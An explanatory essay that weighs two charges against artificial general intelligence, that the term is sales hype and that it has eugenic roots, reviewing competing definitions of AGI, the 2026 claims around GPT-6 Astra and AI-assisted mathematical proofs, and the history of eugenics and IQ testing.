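# Artificial General Intelligence: The Charge of Hype and the Charge of Eugenic Roots

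## What AGI means and what eugenics was

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its mission in terms of AGI, and by September 2026 senior figures in the industry were saying it had arrived. Critics make two charges against the project. The first is that AGI is hype, meaning that claims about the technology outrun the evidence and serve to attract money, attention or power. *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, calls the term a "vague signifier" that helps technology executives raise billions and avoid accountability. The second charge is that AGI has eugenic roots. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the wish to build it to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve humanity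 by controlling who had children.

Some people make both charges. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats "AI" as a marketing term and also calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". But evidence that AGI is oversold is not evidence that it has bad origins, or vice versa. Two chemists oversold cold fusion in 1989, but the idea had no sinister origins. The Saturn V rocket took astronauts to the Moon, although the team that developed it was led by engineers who had built the V-2 for the Nazi state with slave labour.

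### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating factories and fully automated arms production would destabilise any standoff between roughly equal powers, because whoever started building first would gain a lead that doubled with every cycle. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI that would at least equal the human brain in speed and complexity. It would be able to reason with general knowledge and do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could take a person's place in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

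The term spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel expected its working title, "Real AI", to cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less. The philosopher John Searle had already used "Strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. Goertzel also liked that the new name echoed psychology's "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he had doubts about "general" because every real system is better at some problems than others. The book is dated 2007, though Goertzel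 remembers it as 2005. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

In those years AGI was unfashionable. Research funding had dried up after earlier promises failed, and Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that business leaders then adopted the term and its meaning shifted.

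OpenAI did the most to bring the term AGI into business. In April 2018 it published a charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up as OpenAI going "all-in on AGI". The charter's definition of AGI is still the one people in the industry quote most. OpenAI has since become less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

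### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's definition is similar, since both depend on whether a machine can replace a person in a job. In principle, someone could check OpenAI's definition against the labour market, but "most" and "work" are imprecise. Nobody has fixed the list of jobs, how to weight them, or whether manual labour counts.

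In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead compare the machine with a well-educated adult. To count as AGI, it must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as that person and be at least as good at them. They borrow a model of human abilities from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and split intelligence into ten parts, such as general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each part makes up 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors state that they are not measuring economic value or predicting automation, and they leave out physical skills.

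Adding up the ten parts lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A formula that penalises uneven scores gives GPT-5 about 24% on the same results.

The formal definition drops the comparison with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into an equation:

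Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game, a maze or a chess match. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. Simple environments dominate the sum, but there are infinitely many complicated ones, and a high score requires doing well across many of them.

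Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but this success carries little weight because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue achieves next to nothing in other environments. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter concede that no algorithm can calculate K in general, so their equation defines intelligence as they see it but doesn't provide a practical test. It also sets no threshold above which an agent counts as AGI.

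### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, set off the latest argument. Such a model begins as a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every "token", which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, including ones in mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. OpenAI's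 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research on both the initial training and reinforcement learning. Critics and defenders mostly agree on this description but disagree on what follows from it. Bender sees such a system as a model of how word forms are distributed in text, whose output people mistake for reasoning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world.

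After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his personal view: "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition of AGI or named a test for it, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

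Astra doesn't seem to meet OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI. The company reported that it scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of AI agents on computer work. Those scores don't compare Astra with human workers, so they don't settle the question alone. But a great deal of paid work, such as nursing, cooking and building, is physical, and a language model can't do physical work by itself. The claim that Astra meets the definition is much more plausible if "work" means only work done at a screen, which is narrower than what OpenAI promised in its charter.

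Under the cognitive definition, a system must be able to store new long-term memories to count as AGI. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, and a successor that mastered the other nine without it would reach only 90%. Astra could therefore outdo most mathematicians and still not be AGI.

The formal definition doesn't provide a yes-or-no test for AGI. The nearest practical test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. These results are strong evidence of the kind of flexibility Deep Blue lacked, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

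Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig set a much lower bar. They argued in 2023 that the language models of that time already counted as AGI, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On their view, a system can be general without being very good, as early chatbots were, or superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator. Astra easily meets this definition, but so do older models that nobody would now pay for.

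The claim "AGI has arrived" can therefore be true, false or undecidable for the same machine, depending on the definition. This supports the charge of hype, at least against people who announce AGI without saying what they mean, but it doesn't show that the underlying abilities are missing. Each of the definitions above is specific enough to argue about, and two of them include numbers.

### Eugenics from Galton to the 1970s

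Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population by influencing who has children or which traits they inherit. The idea is at least as old as Plato, who recommended selective breeding for the ruling class of his ideal city. The modern movement began with Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton argued that natural selection no longer removed the weak in mind and body. He believed that paupers and criminals were having children at a dangerous rate, while the most capable people married late and had few. The reference article *Eugenics, History of* describes his remedy as artificial selection applied to people. In 1883 Galton named the programme "eugenics", from the Greek for "well-born".

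Eugenics had two branches. Positive eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have more children, and negative eugenics discouraged or prevented others from having any. The British physician Caleb Saleeby, quoted by the Eugenics Archives, wrote that positive eugenics would encourage "the parenthood of the worthy" and negative eugenics would discourage that of the unworthy, among whom he counted deaf people and the "feeble-minded". In the United States, families competed for prizes at county fairs, where judges examined them much as they examined livestock, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Negative eugenics meant bans on marriage, confinement in institutions and, above all, sterilisation.

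Mental tests gave officials a way to decide who belonged in which group. Galton had tried measuring reaction times and the ability to tell sounds apart, without much success. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced a more useful test to assess children who were struggling at school. It consisted of 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and defining words. American psychologists put it to other uses. Henry Goddard used it to grade the "feeble-minded" at an institution in New Jersey, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised it into the Stanford-Binet test. Both men supported eugenics, and both thought a low score revealed a hereditary defect. Many eugenicists assumed the same of poverty, vagrancy and prostitution.

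Virginia had committed a young woman named Carrie Buck to a state institution and wanted to sterilise her under a new law. On the Stanford-Binet test she had scored a mental age of nine and her mother just under eight, and a social worker thought her baby seemed not quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court allowed the sterilisation by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Historians have since found that the Court's account of the case was almost entirely wrong. Buck said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her, her lawyer supported sterilisation and hardly contested the evidence, and her daughter later made her school's honour roll.

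More than thirty American states passed sterilisation laws. Historians usually estimate that 60,000 or more people were sterilised under them, about a third in California. Prejudice strongly influenced who was sterilised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alarm over low birth rates among white Protestants compared with Catholic immigrants from Ireland and Italy, and how the label "feeble-minded" became linked to race, class and sex.

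Eugenics had followers in most political camps. In Britain, the socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb supported it, and so did Winston Churchill. The American birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the inventor Alexander Graham Bell were also eugenicists. Sweden passed its sterilisation law in 1934 under a Social Democratic government and had sterilised some 63,000 people by the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure. The Catholic Church was the movement's most consistent opponent and condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930.

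Germany went furthest. German scientists had studied American methods, and in July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took power, his government passed the Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring. It allowed special courts to order sterilisation for conditions that included "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and severe alcoholism. Doctors sterilised roughly 400,000 people under it. In 1939 the regime began killing disabled people in institutions, whom it called "unworthy of life". Some of the staff who ran the gas chambers used in these killings later ran the death camps in occupied Poland.

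The science of eugenics had been in doubt long before that. If a disease appears only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, and it affects one person in 10,000, then about one person in 50 is a healthy carrier, with a single copy. Sterilising every affected person leaves nearly all copies of the gene in the population, so it takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to halve how common the gene is. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, but it did little to slow the passage of sterilisation laws.

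The association with Nazi Germany damaged the name of eugenics far more than the practice. Eugenics societies around the world renamed themselves after 1945; the American one became the Society for the Study of Social Biology. But involuntary sterilisation of "feeble-minded" women continued in several American states and officially ended only in the late 1970s.

### What made it wrong

Nearly everyone now agrees that the history of eugenics involved serious wrongs, but people agree less on what made it wrong. That disagreement matters here because people who call something "eugenic" may have quite different faults in mind.

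The most familiar objection to eugenics is that states coerced people, sterilizing them or locking them up to stop them from having children. This explains the horror of *Buck v. Bell* very well, but it gives little reason to object to the county-fair contests, which nobody had to enter. It also suits defenders of "liberal" eugenics, who would let parents choose their children's genes so long as the state compels no one.

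Another answer, that the science was false, is true but incomplete. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls the old eugenicists' views of race, intelligence and genetics "hopelessly wrong", and Punnett's arithmetic shows that even their better ideas would not have worked. But if false science were the only problem, a state with accurate genetics could justifiably bring back compulsory sterilisation, and very few people would accept that.

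The remaining account of what was wrong with eugenics is that it ranked human worth. *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences* (Wilson, 2024) describes eugenic thinking as sorting people into kinds by the desirable or undesirable traits they are likely to pass on. Saleeby's talk of worthy and unworthy parents is the clearest example. This account is the broadest, because on it the contests were wrong as well as the operations, and both would have been wrong even if the genetics had been sound. It is hard to say how far the account extends. Parents who hope to spare a child a fatal disease prefer one trait to another. Most people deny that this preference implies anything about the worth of those who have the disease, but some critics of genetic selection think it does.

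No AI company sterilises anyone or tells people whom to marry. To succeed, the eugenics charge against AGI would therefore have to rest mainly on the science of intelligence or the ranking of people, rather than on coercion.

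## The case that AGI is near or already here

People who think AGI is near or already here argue roughly that AI systems now do expert mental work in many fields, that the range and difficulty of that work keep growing, and that nobody has found a barrier that will stop the growth. They conclude that general intelligence has arrived or soon will.

### Mathematics

The best evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some easily located ones. If so, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians have the best possible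 limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

False proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year. Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Nobody can read that much code, so other people had to make sure it didn't prove a subtly different statement or exploit a bug in the checking software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed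 that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities certified the result the day after its release.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, recompiled all 175,187 files and found no errors. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. But mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers lacks full proofs in ordinary mathematical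 language for thirteen of the statements it needs.

The Riemann hypothesis is well known, so the result is not open to the common objection that AI has only solved obscure problems in mathematics. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that some of the open problems AI had solved from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. It is too early to say how original the Riemann proof is, although the Lean and Mathlib communities write of "the new ideas in this proof".

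It is weaker evidence that AI can do such work alone. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is unclear how far Claude would have got without a number theorist steering it.

AI also had a large part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents, models set up to work through a task over many steps, found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York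 University, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it stronger than OpenAI's for that reason.

Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the September proof. He says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points to the earlier human research and asks what counts as an AI discovery. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents completed an approach that people had started, which is still remarkable but a lesser achievement than finding the approach themselves.

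Claude has also done a great deal of more routine mathematics. In September 2026 it turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). People had expected this to take years. The work required no new theorem and in most respects resembled a very large programming project.

### Software and research

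AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). It also reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

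These figures measure how much code Anthropic produces, and 45 times as much code is probably not 45 times as much useful work. Machine-written code can be far longer than it needs to be. The first Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as the version that replaced it five days later.

Anthropic's estimate for research matters more to the argument, because progress could speed up further if AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact level deserves some doubt. The rise is harder to dismiss, unless the ratings became much more generous in those six months. Similarly, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was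 its first model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise.

The range of work AI can do is growing too. OpenAI said that Astra could lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explains that Astra uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a special connection to each one. This makes it more general in practice, because most office work already happens in such programs. Fried adds that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

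### Whether anything will stop the growth

Brockman thinks researchers have settled how far models trained on text can go. "We have definitively answered that question", he told Kantrowitz earlier in 2026 in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that such models would reach AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Human brains separate language from other abilities, so some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning. A model can also use other software for tasks it does poorly, as a person uses a calculator.

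Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unconvinced. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than the entire internet. That is a reasonable research goal, but it is stricter than most definitions of AGI, which concern what a system can do, regardless of how much it has read.

The claim that no known barrier exists is the weakest part of the case, because a barrier could exist without anyone knowing about it. Airliners got faster for decades until their cruising speed stopped rising around 1960. Concorde showed that faster airliners were physically possible, but they cost too much to run. AI could likewise run into an unidentified limit of cost, data or method.

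Another, more specific reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to running a school or advising a grieving client, where people disagree about what success is and may not know for years whether they achieved it. The 2026 record would be much stronger evidence of imminent AGI if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over well to such work. Supporters can reply that the models already write, translate and explain things competently, although no computer can mark those tasks as simply right or wrong.

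### The "AGI era"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, came out on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release.

On another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, Altman said that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, an earlier model, was close to the threshold, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese article on the interview. He seems to have thought that the technology was arriving but that the term "AGI" was no longer useful.

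Brockman still used the term AGI. At a press briefing on Astra, he said that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He particularly emphasized Astra's use of computers, which he said was often superhuman in speed. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and many headlines repeated the phrase.

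Brockman was more cautious about what he meant by AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from a report in The New Stack. Siegler, a technology writer who admires the progress in AI, found the announcement flippant and complained that his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

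A "spiritual concept" is hard to reconcile with the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, which someone could at least try to show that a machine fails. Nobody can show that a machine fails a spiritual definition, so the briefing adds very little to the evidence that AGI has arrived. That evidence has to come from what Astra and other models can do.

A few days later, Jensen Huang declared in a post that AGI had arrived. His company, Nvidia, had made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out that he had declared this before and that the new post also promoted Nvidia's chips.

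Several specialists disagreed with Brockman. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

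Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she questioned why it should set the threshold for intelligence. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what. In her view AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by, but without a definition nobody can establish that Astra isn't AGI either.

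Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first remark leaves open how much of his work Astra can't do. If it could do everything he can, most people would call it AGI. The second was soon out of date, because eleven weeks after Astra's release, Alpöge and Claude had proved a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

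### The argument in *Nature*

A more careful case for AGI had appeared months before, on 2 February 2026, when *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four work across philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that humans have general intelligence. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer this from how they talk, behave and solve problems. Chen and his co-authors want us to judge machines the same way, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports.

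They sort the evidence by how demanding it is. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the levels:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
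- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

The four argued that leading models had already reached the expert level, and that this is more than we require of people to consider them generally intelligent. The Riemann proof, which came later, is arguably an example of the superhuman level, although Claude had an expert's help.

Much of their article answers objections. Some critics seem to expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem. Chen replies that no individual human can do that, and that these critics are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans. The article gives a similar answer to the objection that language models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. People have false memories and cognitive biases, and we still call them intelligent.

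Chen and his co-authors reject critics' claim that intelligence requires a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They accept that current models don't set their own goals, but they compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. They also don't think it matters that models need far more examples than children do, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a single year.

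The reply about perfection works well against people who demand flawless expertise, but less well against Walsh, who expects Astra to fail at things almost any child can do. The definition says "almost all" tasks, so it allows some such failures. The dispute is then about how many there are and how much they matter, and current systems are still uneven.

Their reply about bodies drew more criticism. On Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for counting movement among those abilities. They could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to mental work, but their claim would then be narrower than it first sounds. Will Conner argued that Hawking is a poor example, because he had a body and pursued his own goals. Conner understands the embodiment objection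 as a question about whether a system can take in feedback from its surroundings and adapt. This objection is better than the one the article answers, but it had lost some of its force by September, when Astra was working out the goals of unfamiliar games without instructions.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the whole method of judging intelligence by behaviour. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its answers in a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we also need to consider how a system produces its answers. When a human answers well, we already know that a human brain produced the answer, but we have no such knowledge about a computer.

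Maudlin's table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and his co-authors need only claim that good answers are strong evidence of it, and the table undermines that claim less. Someone must put every answer into the table beforehand, whereas nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put into Claude.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection. He argues that although we don't fully know how human minds work, we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. To establish AGI, researchers would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

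No machine could meet this standard, since the mechanism of any computer program accounts for everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, but we wouldn't then conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. A test that scored only the final verdicts would miss this weakness. But the researchers found it by observing what the models did, so it is a reason to improve tests of behaviour, not to give up on them.

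### Forecasts

People who follow the same evidence closely still disagree about how long AGI will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

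The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Some economists have predicted much smaller effects. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite a 2025 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI automation would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That would be a very modest gain from a technology that could do most human work. But Acemoglu made the estimate before the advances of 2026, and it would be far too low if either Patel or Erdil is right about the next decade or so.

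Patel's and Erdil's dates differ partly because they are predicting different things. An AI could match the best experts in every field years before companies automated all the work those experts do, because companies would still have to build equipment, change their procedures and satisfy regulators. Even Erdil's median date falls within the working lives of most people employed today.

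## The case that AGI is a sales term

Some people who call AGI hype mean only that the term has no fixed meaning. Others add that this vagueness helps sellers, who can promise AGI without anyone being able to tell whether they have delivered it. Critics also argue that the promise of AGI attracts money and persuades politicians to leave the industry alone, and that talk about future machines hides the harm present ones do. Any of these claims could be true of a technology that works. Britain got its railways even though promoters misled many investors in the 1840s.

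Few people dispute that AGI lacks a fixed meaning. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorted the definitions then in use and found that they differ in what they require a machine to do. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, had proposed a test in which the machine turns $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, wanted it to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A trading program could conceivably pass Suleyman's test without being able to pass Wozniak's.

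Blili-Hamelin and two co-authors don't expect more research to settle the matter, because the word "intelligence" praises as well as describes. Philosophers call this kind of concept "thick", and "healthy" is another example. Anyone who defines AGI is therefore also deciding which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition, for example, covers only economically valuable work, which leaves out looking after your own children. The three accept value judgments but object when people present them as technical findings. They also warn critics of AGI against treating it as a single idea.

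The charge that AGI is a sales term needs evidence that somebody gains from the term's vagueness. Vagueness alone isn't enough, since biologists still argue about what a species is and nobody suspects them of dishonesty.

### Who gains

Hanna and Bender think the people who say they are building AGI either define it to suit their business arrangements or don't define it at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Hanna and Bender think the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did until advertisers overused it.

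Once people believe that a program for predicting words is on its way to AGI, they may expect it to solve problems that have little to do with words. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could solve the state's traffic problems and homelessness. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said we needn't worry about emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender see such promises as an excuse to neglect measures governments could take now. Sam Altman's idea of "universal basic compute" would give everyone a share of an AGI's computing time. Hanna and Bender are equally unimpressed by this, since people who lose their wages will still need to pay rent.

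Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI bring money and favourable laws. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres, beside President Trump and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". That spring the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate and the House vote. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to one, so the promises did very little for the industry there.

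In her encyclopedia article, Bender traces the sales pitch to the beginning of the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal. He and his colleagues wanted to work on a mixture of problems, including programming languages and artificial neurons, and needed a name that would cover them all and appeal to a funder. Overpromising later hurt the field, and governments cut its funding after an American report in 1966 and a British one in 1973 contrasted the researchers' enthusiasm with their results.

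Bender argues that the name still misleads people in the same way. Companies use "AI" for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or recognise faces. The shared name suggests that one flexible machine does all of these things, when each program was built separately for its own job. That was a fair description of the field for decades, but it fits a model like GPT-6 Astra much less well, because the same system writes, programs, proves theorems and operates a spreadsheet.

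### How deep hype works

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain how a promise like this can last for years unfulfilled. With ordinary hype, expectations rise, the product disappoints and attention soon moves elsewhere. A narrow promise, such as that insulin will control a patient's blood sugar, is also easy to check. "Deep hype" involves promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which hardly anyone can check in the present.

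Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come or how it would make money, so each audience can fill these gaps with its own hopes. Companies then make the imagined machine feel real with scenarios, prototypes and technical papers, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions". These carry the authority of science, so people don't recognise them as fiction.

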